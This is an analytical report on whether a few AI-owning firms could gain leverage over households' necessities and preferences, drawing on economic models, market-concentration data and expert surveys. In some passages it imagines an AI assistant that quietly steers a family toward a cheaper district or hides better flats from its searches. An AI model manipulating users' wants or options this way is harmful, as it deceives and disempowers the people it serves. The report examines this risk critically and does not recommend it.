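# Control over necessities and preferences by a few AI-owning firms in a post-scarcity economy

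## The scenario and the argument behind it

A post-scarcity economy is one that can produce necessities for everyone at very low cost and with little human work. Accounts of such an economy often leave open who would own the machines, and whether the owners could use their role as suppliers to influence how people live and what they want.

An invented household of two adults, two children and a grandmother with a heart condition lives in a city where robots do most of the farming, building and nursing. One company grows and delivers their food and owns their flat. Another sells them electricity, runs the clinic that manages the grandmother's medication, and supplies the AI assistant they use to order food, book appointments, read the news and complain to both companies. Neither adult has had paid work for six years. A monthly state payment covers the bills, and the state raises most of its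 revenue by taxing the two companies. In most material respects, the family lives better than a middle-class family does now.

The two companies could probably get small things from this household without any threat, such as agreement to new terms that nobody reads or a camera in the kitchen. They would meet more resistance if they told the family to move to a cheaper district, or told the father to take down a post criticising the clinic. Whether they got their way would depend on whether another company would take the family on, whether a court would strike the demand down, and whether the state could keep paying against the companies' wishes. The companies might also get some things without asking. If the assistant spent a year mentioning how pleasant the cheaper district is, the family might apply to move there.

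### What stays scarce

In this report, necessities are food, housing, energy and health care, as well as communication and AI services where social life requires them. An AI-owning firm is a company that owns or controls advanced AI models, the computing power that runs them, or the automated production built on them.

The best-known forecast of abundance is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, by the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930). Writing during the Depression, he expected living standards in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He thought that by then, barring major wars and large population growth, humanity might have solved its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, or have a solution in sight. His argument distinguishes absolute needs from relative ones. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and these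 needs can be satisfied. People feel relative needs only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours, and these needs may have no limit, since they rise with the general standard of living. Keynes treated technological unemployment as a temporary maladjustment and suggested a fifteen-hour week to share the remaining work. Basu (2024), in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, judges the prediction of an age of leisure very inaccurate, though the growth figures have held up much better.

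Keynes says little about ownership. He asks his readers to suppose that "we are all of us, on the average, eight times better off", but the average could rise that much while a few people held nearly all the wealth. His own example of growth is an investment, whose returns go to whoever owns it. Elizabeth I invested about £40,000 of Drake's plunder in the Levant Company, and Keynes estimated that the same sum, compounding at 3¼ per cent, would have grown to roughly the £4 billion that Britain held in foreign investments in 1930.

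Fred Hirsch, an economist and former financial editor of *The Economist*, took up relative needs in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). The book defines the positional economy as the goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are scarce, either absolutely or because society makes them so, or that get worse through crowding as more people use them (quoted by his son Donald in *Note Biografiche*, a collection of family reflections on his work). In the material economy, by contrast, higher productivity can keep raising supply. Routledge, the book's publisher, lists flushing toilets and high-quality food as material goods, and a Rembrandt and an elite private education as positional ones. The dictionary entry *positional economy* gives a simpler example, that not everyone can be president of the company. According to Hirsch's chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, no amount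 of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership.

In an automated economy, land in good locations, status, human attention and political office would stay scarce. Attention is limited because a person has perhaps sixteen waking hours a day, and political office because a country has one head of government at a time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as machines meet more needs cheaply, the pursuit of status will drive more of economic value, and that cryptographic proof of human origin will be used to keep some goods rare on purpose.

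A firm that no longer needs people's work could still have a motive for controlling them. The household above still has votes, attention and a flat that may stand on valuable land, and its members can admire or despise the firm's owners. If a provider wants anything from people in a post-scarcity economy, it will probably be something positional.

Necessities and scarce goods also overlap. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists energy, land and human time among the things that AI will leave limited, and households need energy and somewhere to live. Donald Hirsch argues in *Note Biografiche* that if governments cap carbon emissions strictly, permits to emit become a positional good, even though countries need them to produce essentials.

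### Why cheap production does not settle who gets the goods

However little a loaf costs to make, a person needs some claim on it: money, a share in the bakery or a legal right. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, puts this into a small model. People buy an automated good whose price *q* falls towards zero as machines improve, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a third good that stands for everything else and serves as the unit of account. Let *M* be the economy's total stock of that third good, *X* the quantity of the automated good, *S* the amount of land and *p* its price, and let β and γ be the weights that people put on land and on everything else. Then

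*pS* = (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*).

With Song's logarithmic preferences, each person spends β/γ times as much on land as on everything else, where "everything else" is whatever part of *M* the automated sector has not used up. Total land rent therefore rises when total spending on the automated good, *qX*, falls. A lower price does not guarantee that spending falls, because people may buy so much more of the good that their spending holds steady or grows.

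When people are alike, which of these happens depends on how fast their appetite for the automated good fades. In Song's simulations, the price of land fell by 3.7 units when appetite faded slowly, did not change in the borderline case, and rose by 7.1 units when appetite faded fast. If Keynes was right that people can have enough food and medicine, appetite for necessities fades fast, and making them nearly free would raise the price of land.

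The model also gives each person's share of the land. Once spending on the automated good has settled, the share is

*u* = (1 − δ)μ + δε,

where μ is the person's share of remaining purchasing power, ε is the person's share of land ownership and δ = β/(β + γ). With δ at one half, somebody with average purchasing power and no land ends up with half an average share. Somebody with almost no purchasing power and no land ends up with almost nothing, and cheaper machines do not change that.

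Owning the machines may not stay profitable forever. Song finds that the rent on a fixed stock of computing power can fall to practically zero as each unit becomes more productive, but that it persists if computing capacity remains the bottleneck on output.

Song used generative AI extensively for the derivations and says the proofs still need a final manual check. The equation for land rent is reliable because it follows from the assumptions in two steps. All the reported numbers are synthetic, so the simulation figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The most important assumption for the household is that competition keeps the price of the automated good equal to its cost. Song concedes that market power could keep the price higher and that control rights can matter beyond the income they bring. A sole supplier could keep the savings for itself or pass them on with conditions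 attached.

### Control over supply and control over wants

A firm has economic control, or leverage, when it can get something from people by threatening to withhold what they need. Psychological control works on what people want and what they attend to. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether people's options or their wants have changed. If the family moves because the landlord will otherwise end the lease, it has worse options but wants the same things as before. If it moves because a year of conversation with the assistant has altered its taste in neighbourhoods, its wants have changed even though its options are the same.

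A threat works only if its target knows about it, so people under economic control can usually tell what is being done to them, and a rival supplier can free them from it. Influence over people's wants may work best when nobody notices it, and switching suppliers does not help much if the new assistant influences them in the same way. Some cases are mixed. For example, an assistant that hides the better flats from a family's search results leaves the family's tastes alone but limits the options they know about.

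Firms have also long shaped people's wants for profit. In *Note Biografiche*, Philip Hirsch, another of Fred's sons, compares Thai advertising of the early 1980s with that of the early 2000s and thinks that advertising both reflected a change in values and helped cause it. An AI assistant might shape wants better than a billboard does, and how much better is an empirical question.

A firm could lawfully acquire both kinds of control through ordinary sales, leases and software updates, without seizing a government or an army by coup, fraud or sabotage. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours similarly separates power grabs from economic forces and from interference with people's ability to understand events.

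### The argument in six premises

The worry about the household, stated generally, comes to this:

1. A few AI-owning firms control the production of necessities.
2. Most people can no longer earn a living and have no other secure claim on what the economy produces.
3. They therefore depend on those firms, either directly or through a state that the firms fund.
4. Dependence lets the provider set conditions on how people live.
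5. AI lets the provider shape what people want.
6. The means of correction, such as strikes, elections, courts and competition, weaken too.

If all six hold, a few firms would have lasting influence over both the lives and the preferences of most people.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Automated production might be cheap enough for towns and cooperatives to run their own (premise 1). People might lose their wages but still own shares or land, or have a legal right to an income (premise 2). A state could own the productive assets, or tax them in a way that the firms cannot obstruct, so that its citizens would not depend on the firms' goodwill (premise 3). People might depend on a firm that still has little bargaining power over them, because the law forbids it to impose conditions or because it has nothing to gain from imposing them (premise 4). AI persuasion might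 be weak, or rival assistants might cancel out each other's influence (premise 5). Voters and judges could keep their power after strikers have lost theirs (premise 6). *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, defends premise 6 more fully.

Economic control requires the first four premises together and is much weaker if any of them fails. Psychological control requires much less, since a person with a good job and a paid-off house may talk to the same assistant as everyone else. Premise 6 mostly affects how long either kind of control would last. The premises are also not independent. A firm large enough to dominate the food supply would have the money to lobby regulators and buy up competitors, so evidence for premise 1 is some evidence for premise 6. Nearly all the premises are matters of degree. For example, "a few firms" could mean two or twenty, and the household's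 position would be very different with two firms than with twenty.

### How AI-risk specialists rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify a related risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several anonymous rounds and members can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), looking five years ahead. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

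One of the 24 was power centralization, in which AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI, and this leads to unfair distribution and more inequality.

| Measure for power centralization | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean severity, business as usual | 3.47 out of 5 (fourth of 24 risks) |
| Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1–24.8%) |
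| The same, if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures | 11% |
| Share of experts naming it among their three top concerns | 23.5% (second of 24 risks) |

Only the 80 panellists who claimed expertise in power centralization could rate its severity and probability, but the whole panel could choose it as a top concern. The experts agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to this risk.

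These figures show that many people who work on AI risk take power centralization about as seriously as weapons and cyberattacks. The figures are less trustworthy as probabilities. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panellists are not forecasters with a track record, that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled generalist forecasters do. They also list power centralization among the risks on which experts disagreed more, which they attribute to a lack of historical base rates.

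The 18% is not an estimate of the six-premise argument. It covers only the period to 2030, the definition does not mention necessities, and the study treats loss of human agency separately. The panellists' written reasons suggest that they had quite different outcomes in mind. For the "severe" band, one described AI start-ups failing and investors losing between $100 million and $10 billion. Another expected very rich AI companies to buy up so much housing and other physical assets that everyone else would face a cost-of-living crisis. A third, whose answer came closest to the household's situation, imagined people handing over more and more decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, losing the habit of critical thought and leaving the owners with more influence.

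## Whether a few firms would control the production of necessities

The household's groceries come from four layers of production. Some companies make chips and run data centres, some train AI models, some build the robots and factories that the models operate, and some use those machines to produce food, housing, electricity and medical care. One company could own all four layers, but at present mostly different companies own them. Premise 1, that a few AI-owning firms control the production of necessities, depends heavily on whether concentration in one layer spreads to the next.

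### From chips to groceries

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's market share *s* and adds up the results:

*HHI* = 10,000 × Σ*s*²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the index to compare the steps in making an AI model, with figures as of July 2026.

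| Step | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into an AI chip | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of AI models | Top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

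About a dozen companies compete to sell access to AI models, even though the leading models depend on chip-printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and mostly on chip packaging from one Taiwanese company. ASML earns its money by selling machines, so it gains little from having fewer customers. The danger is greater when a supplier also competes with its customers, because it can then refuse to supply them and take over their business, a practice economists call foreclosure.

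Akimitsu's chain ends with the AI model, and the argument about robots is still mostly about what could happen. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn that robots could make their owners so productive that other people come to depend on those owners for goods and services. They think this matters more for robots than for chatbots because human strength and energy limit how much food people can grow and how much shelter they can build. They also mention open-source resources from the robotics companies Physical Intelligence and Unitree, which could help newcomers.

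Farms, flats and clinics have many owners in most countries, and having the best AI model does not give a company ownership of them. To control food production, for example, the company would have to buy farms, undercut the farmers, or sell them something they could not get elsewhere.

### Reasons to expect concentration

Training an AI model is expensive, while answering one more question with it is cheap. Railways have a similar cost pattern, and it can produce a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, the condition is

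*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂).

Suppose a model costs *F* to train and *c* per answer. One firm would spend *F* + *cQ* to supply *Q* answers, while two firms sharing the market would spend 2*F* + *cQ* because each has to train its own model. Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies.

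A newcomer also has to find computing power. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of research and legal documents, Marciniak (2026) describes a cycle in which firms that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance train better models, attract customers, and use the revenue to pay for more data centres. Waiting for electricity slows newcomers further. According to Akimitsu, the typical wait to connect a new generator to the grid in the United States is about five years, up from under two years in 2008.

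AI that speeds up AI research could make a small lead much more valuable. Suppose a follower always stays six months behind. If the leader's capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If using AI to do the research cuts the doubling time to two months, the leader is eight times as capable. Followers might shorten the six-month gap by using AI for research too, but that depends on whether they can get good enough models. A firm that restricts its strongest model to its own staff and a few chosen customers benefits from it before rivals can buy it or study its answers.

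Vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers of the AI supply chain, would extend concentration furthest towards households. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a cloud company that favours its own models and applications over those of competitors who rent its servers. Marciniak adds that a customer who has fitted its data, security and staff training to one company's products may find it expensive to leave, and that models from rival brands may all run on the same cloud or chips. Marciniak's article is a narrative review and does not calculate how concentrated the industry is, so it is better evidence for how these mechanisms work than for how strong they are.

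### The case that two firms will pull away

In April 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith combined several of these mechanisms in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*. In December 2025, he had wondered whether AI would become a vital industry with low profits, like airlines or solar power. The success of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, made him less sure that it would. Businesses were paying large sums for them, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to dominate the market, and Meta and xAI, recently at or near the frontier, seemed unable to keep up.

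Smith thought cybersecurity could widen the gap. Anthropic had delayed the wide release of a model called Mythos because it was too good at hacking, and planned to use it first to look for flaws in critical systems. If attackers have a very strong model, defenders need one at least as strong, so neither side can settle for a cheaper one. Smith expected similar arms races in financial trading, litigation, fraud prevention and advertising. In all these fields a strong model is a positional good in Hirsch's sense, since its value depends on how strong the other side's model is.

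Growing potatoes is much less of an arms race. A farm robot running last year's model digs up the same crop whatever model the neighbouring farm uses. The arms-race argument therefore better explains how two firms might become extremely rich than how they would come to produce people's food. They could still gain control of necessities by spending that wealth. Noahpinion raises the possibility that a few people end up with most of the economy's purchasing power, and those people could buy farmland, housing and clinics.

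Smith is not certain any of this will happen. He grants that some people doubt the claims about Mythos, and that if progress slows, Google and the Chinese developers could catch up and drive down profits. He also quotes the economist Jason Furman, who concluded that "the leading edge of A.I. has become fiercely competitive" while other industries had consolidated.

### The case against a natural monopoly

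Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training a model is expensive and each answer is cheap to produce. They argue that whether this creates a natural monopoly depends on the size of the training cost relative to the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5, about $5 billion a year to run its models, and more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On these figures, a second firm that repeated the training run would add a sixth to the total cost, and the market could easily pay for both runs.

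The $1 billion estimate is speculative, however, and may leave out most of the fixed cost. Leading AI companies were losing a lot of money when Goldstein and Salib wrote, which they attribute to heavy investment in research and growth. If a company has to repeat that investment every year to stay at the frontier, a newcomer has to match it too, and it is much larger than the cost of one training run.

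Their second argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. They also rely on a scaling law in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to a small exponent. With an illustrative exponent of 0.1, doubling performance takes 1,024 times as much computing power, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power still reaches about 79% of the leader's performance. That might be good enough for sorting parcels but not for managing the grandmother's heart medication.

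The argument here depends mostly on the scaling law. If costs halve every eight months, a follower who waits six months still pays about 59% of the original price for an equally good model. Goldstein and Salib's main example appears to show a larger saving. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a clearly better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model. The reply is that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now use what DeepSeek published.

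The dispute over user data is harder to settle. If more users mean better training data, and better data attract more users, an early lead could grow until nobody can challenge it. Goldstein and Salib think this matters little now that developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The scarce resource is then a good set of problems, which engineers can build without customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the market tips towards monopoly when the effect of data on quality is strong relative to how quickly data lose their value. The paper predicts that training on human feedback and on synthetic data will push the industry past that point.

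Each side may be right about a different product. A model can learn algebra from problems with known answers, but no such answers exist for what this particular family likes to eat or which tone of voice calms the grandmother. The household's kitchen assistant would probably gain more from user data than a model that designs bridges would.

Goldstein and Salib also point out that customers may pay for several models with different strengths, and that past leads have not lasted. In 2017 Google had just invented the architecture behind modern language models and had plenty of money and computing power, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Goldstein and Salib mostly set vertical integration aside, but they note that it can help competition, as when Google became a rival to Nvidia by making its own AI chips.

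Even if many firms competed to sell cheap AI models, a household could still have only one grocer to buy from. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that AI models will follow the pattern of railways and early utilities, whose prices fell towards commodity levels while the businesses that used them captured most of the value. On that view, concentration among the companies that own farms, shops and clinics would matter more than concentration among AI developers.

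### Market shares, prices and the open-weight lag

Estimates of how concentrated the model market is depend on what is counted. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, tracks which AI companies its mostly American customers pay. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reported that 34.4% of them paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI, which put Anthropic ahead for the first time. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported that the same kind of data showed OpenAI recovering by August. Ramp's figures count paying customers and don't measure how much each one spends.

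Surveys by venture capital firms differ on OpenAI's share of the business market. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that OpenAI's share of business usage fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32% (announced in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025)). a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56%, though falling.

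Akimitsu's 19% figure for the top firm's share comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them, drew about 66% of its activity in July 2026. Akimitsu treats OpenRouter as a proxy for the whole market, but it probably makes the market look less concentrated than it is, because it leaves out people who open ChatGPT directly, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. A concentration index for the assistants that ordinary families use might be well above 1,150.

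The business figures suggest that two strong firms alternate in the lead, while the developer figures suggest a much wider field. Neither looks like a monopoly, but two leading firms would still count as "a few".

AI prices have moved in both directions. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's o3, at $10 per million input tokens, with its more capable successor GPT-5, at $1.25 in August 2025. But The Decoder reports that in 2026 OpenAI raised prices by up to 92% with GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost significantly more than its predecessor. Agents also use more tokens for the same task, so a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls. The Decoder also reports growing use of cheap services that run open models. Competition seems to hold down the price of last year's capabilities better than the price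 of the newest ones.

Goldstein and Salib estimate the lag of open-weight models at roughly six months. For most necessities, a delay of six months or even two years would not matter much once the available models were good enough to run a farm. But the lag is harder to measure when companies restrict the release of their models. If a company uses its best model internally for a year before selling it, a lag counted from the public release leaves out that year.

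### Overcharging and cutting off

Suppose a basket of food costs $100 to produce, of which $10 pays for AI, and one company sells all the AI. If it doubles its price, a farmer who changes nothing pays $20 for AI and $110 in total. Food costs therefore rise by at most 10%, and by less if the farmer can manage with less AI. Akimitsu gives the general rule for small changes,

∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = *θ*,

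where *C* is the cost of the product, *p* the price of the input and *θ* the input's share of the cost. To double the cost of food in this example, the monopolist would have to charge eleven times its old price. Long before that, farmers would be looking for older models or human workers.

AI may account for more than 10% of the cost of producing food in a highly automated economy, because fertiliser, lorries and packaging would depend on AI as well. If AI also accounts for 10% of the cost of everything else the farmer buys, its total share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and doubling its price could raise food costs by up to 19%. If AI were most of the cost of food, a firm with a monopoly over AI could overcharge almost as much as one with a monopoly over food.

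If an AI firm refuses to supply a farm whose machines cannot run without the AI, production stops, even if AI was only a tenth of the cost. The cost share limits how much the firm can overcharge, but the firm's power to cut off the farmer depends on whether the farmer has a substitute and how soon the substitute can be working.

Gallium, a metal used in chips, shows how much the power to cut off a supply can differ from the power to raise prices. It makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in gallium's price hardly affects the price of the chip. The threat to chipmakers, Akimitsu explains, is that they might not get any. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. It placed gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

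How quickly a cut-off takes effect also varies by layer. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing data centres could keep working for years. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut out a customer within hours. A farm that has downloaded an open-weight model and owns the computer it runs on can keep using it for a while after either kind of cut-off.

A company can be powerful even if its profits are low. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 where four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy and take in $10 trillion each. Competition has pushed their profit margins down to 1%, roughly what American grocery stores earn, and wealth inequality has fallen. Goldstein and Salib still describe these companies as immensely powerful, even though they cannot overcharge anyone. Any one of them could cause great damage by switching off its services, unless customers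 could move to the other three in time.

A government, rather than a firm, might cut people off. When Akimitsu groups the developers of leading models by country, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models. Even if a family outside the United States and China could choose among a dozen AI companies, those two governments could decide whether the companies may serve it.

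AI companies can also make necessities scarcer without refusing to serve anyone, by competing for the inputs needed to produce them. Marciniak reports that limited electricity capacity has delayed housing developments in parts of London where data centre operators want the same grid connections.

### The layer that would have to be concentrated

A grocer, landlord, power company or clinic has leverage over a household only if the household has few alternatives where it can shop or live. National figures are a poor guide to this. Akimitsu cites a study by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues which found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally, as can happen when a national chain opens next to a town's only shop. The reverse is also possible, since a country could have fifty automated housing companies but only one in each town.

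A monopoly further back in the supply chain could have the same effect if its owner can make farmers and landlords pass on its conditions. This seems likelier with robots than with chips, and the terms on which people get robots may matter as much as market shares. A farmer who buys robots outright and runs an open-weight model on them has little reason to obey the manufacturer afterwards, but one who rents them, with software the owner can switch off remotely, could lose a harvest for breaking the contract. Perlo and colleagues expect that people without enough capital might have to rent.

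*AI and the Economy* predicts that AI will increase concentration in some sectors and bring new competitors into others, so premise 1 could be true of food but not housing, or of one country but not another. In 2026 the near-monopolies are in chipmaking, among companies that don't sell to families. The economic side of the argument requires concentration in the food, housing, energy and health care that people can buy where they live, or in the machines that every local producer of these things needs. The side about influence over what people want depends on concentration in AI models, because the assistants run on them.

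## What people lose when their work is no longer needed

Premise 2 is only half true of the household. Neither adult can earn a living, but the state payment gives the family a claim on what the economy produces. How secure that claim is depends on why the state keeps paying.

A job gives workers leverage as well as income. An employer loses output when workers strike, has to find a replacement when one of them quits, and may have to back down when enough of them refuse an order. A state payment can replace all of the income but not the leverage, because nobody else suffers if a family stops accepting the money.

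### Wages, the labour share and the cost of a strike

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, as opposed to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. A standard formula for studying it is

*Y* = [*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ]^(1/*r*),

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *a* is the weight on capital, and *r* measures how easily capital can replace labour. If employers compete for workers, the wage *w* equals the extra output from one more unit of labour:

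*w* = ∂*Y*/∂*L* = (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ⁻¹*Y*¹⁻ʳ.

Multiplying by *L* and dividing by *Y* gives the labour share:

*wL*/*Y* = (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ / [*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ].

Let *a* be 0.4, *r* be 0.5 and *L* be 1, and let capital grow from 1 to 100. The top of the fraction stays at 0.6 while the bottom grows from 1 to 4.6, so the labour share falls from 60% to 13%. But output grows 21-fold, so workers earn 4.6 times as much as before despite their smaller share.

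Setting *L* to zero gives the output lost in a strike by the whole workforce. The strike cuts output by 84% when capital is 1, but by only 24% when capital is 100. The workers in this example have therefore gained income but lost leverage. The outcome is quite different for other values of *r*.

| As capital grows from 1 to 100 | *r* = −1 (machines need workers) | *r* = 0.5 (machines replace workers fairly easily) | *r* = 1 (perfect substitutes) |
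|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% → 99% | 60% → 13% | 60% → 1.5% |
| Wage | 2.7 times higher | 4.6 times higher | unchanged |
| Output lost in a total strike | 100% → 100% | 84% → 24% | 60% → 1.5% |

When machines need workers, accumulating more machines mostly benefits the workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) compare the owners of capital in such an economy to owners of desert wells who dig so many new wells that water loses most of its value. Trammell and Patel think past economies worked this way, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. The other two columns are therefore guesses about a future that differs from the past.

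When machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the cost of the machines caps the wage. In the right-hand column, a worker produces 0.6 and a machine 0.4, so one and a half machines can do a worker's job, and no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to rent those machines. If a better design lets half a machine do the job, the cap falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The lower wage might still buy enough food if food became cheap enough, but it might not cover the rent on a flat, since land stays scarce.

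### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how an economy might move from the left of that table to the right. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. As technology improves, machines can perform more of these tasks, and people are needed only for those that still require too much computing power.

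*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises a model in which automation has two opposite effects on wages. It pushes displaced workers into the remaining human tasks, which lowers wages. It also makes investment more profitable, and the resulting extra machines make those tasks more valuable, which raises wages. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is faster, and the paper notes that they may fall even if full automation never arrives.

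Korinek and Suh simulated four paths for automation. On the "business-as-usual" path, the tasks that only people can do shrink by about 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages grow nearly as fast. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse shortly before the last tasks are automated. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. On the fourth path, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but many difficult tasks remain, and wages start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

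"Collapse" means that wages fall to the level of the return on capital. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output at the start to 0.5 after full automation. Output meanwhile grows by 18% a year, so labour's share of it approaches zero even though the wage does not.

These results depend on what stays scarce. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years even on the business-as-usual path. That version probably fits a post-scarcity economy better. But a society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest or judge, even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

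The model has one representative household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When its wages collapse, its investment income more than makes up for the loss. People would become poor in this economy only if somebody else owned the capital.

### Who would own the machines

Most economists who study automation look at wages, but Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) built a theory that also links automation to the distribution of wealth. Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth inequality tends to keep growing unless wars, other shocks or strong redistribution interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital used to lower the return on capital and raise wages, which limited inequality. Once machines can replace all labour, this no longer happens, and nearly everything would eventually belong to those who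 started out richest and saved the most, or to their heirs.

Ordinary households also own capital, through pensions and savings. This would protect a large part of the middle class but do little for the poorest half, many of whom own no shares. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorest half own 1%. Suppose all capital in the middle column of the table, where the wage was originally 0.6, were distributed this way. When capital reaches 100, people in the poorest half would receive about 0.37 each in capital income, less than the old wage, in an economy 21 times as large. The 40% above them would average about 2.8, more than four times the old wage.

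Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is a bad investment for anyone hoping to profit from automation. They are probably right, but a paid-off house also protects its owners from a landlord's threats. The household in the example rents its flat from the company that delivers its food, and owning the flat would reduce that company's leverage by more than one would guess from its market price.

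The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes whether labour's share of income would fall to zero. He argues that this requires either machines that can perfectly substitute for workers in every task or capital that grows without limit. Capital keeps growing only if one more machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% a year however many machines already exist.

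This matters a great deal in the middle column of the table. One more machine there earns

0.16 + 0.24/√*K*,

which falls from 40% when capital is 1 towards 16% as capital grows. If machines have to earn 33%, investment stops when capital has merely doubled, and workers keep about 51% of income. If they have to earn only 10%, investment never stops and the labour share goes to zero.

Albrecht's point is a good reason not to treat a labour share of zero as inevitable, but it isn't a strong reason to expect workers to keep half of income. The progress that makes last year's machine obsolete also makes this year's machine more productive. If overall productivity slightly more than doubled, a new machine in this example would earn more than 33% forever. Albrecht accepts that capital's share might rise to 70% or 80%. For premise 2, the size of labour's share matters less than whether a typical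 person can live on the wage, which is possible even with a small share if total output is large enough.

The two sides also disagree about taxes. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht replies that savers who dislike the tax will invest less, so fewer machines will be built and wages will fall. This is a serious problem while most people still earn wages. It matters much less to a family with no wages to lose, although slower growth would eventually reduce what the state could pay them. Owners can also move their capital abroad, which is a more lasting problem. Trammell and Patel concede that automation makes it worse, because a robot factory can move to a country without skilled workers.

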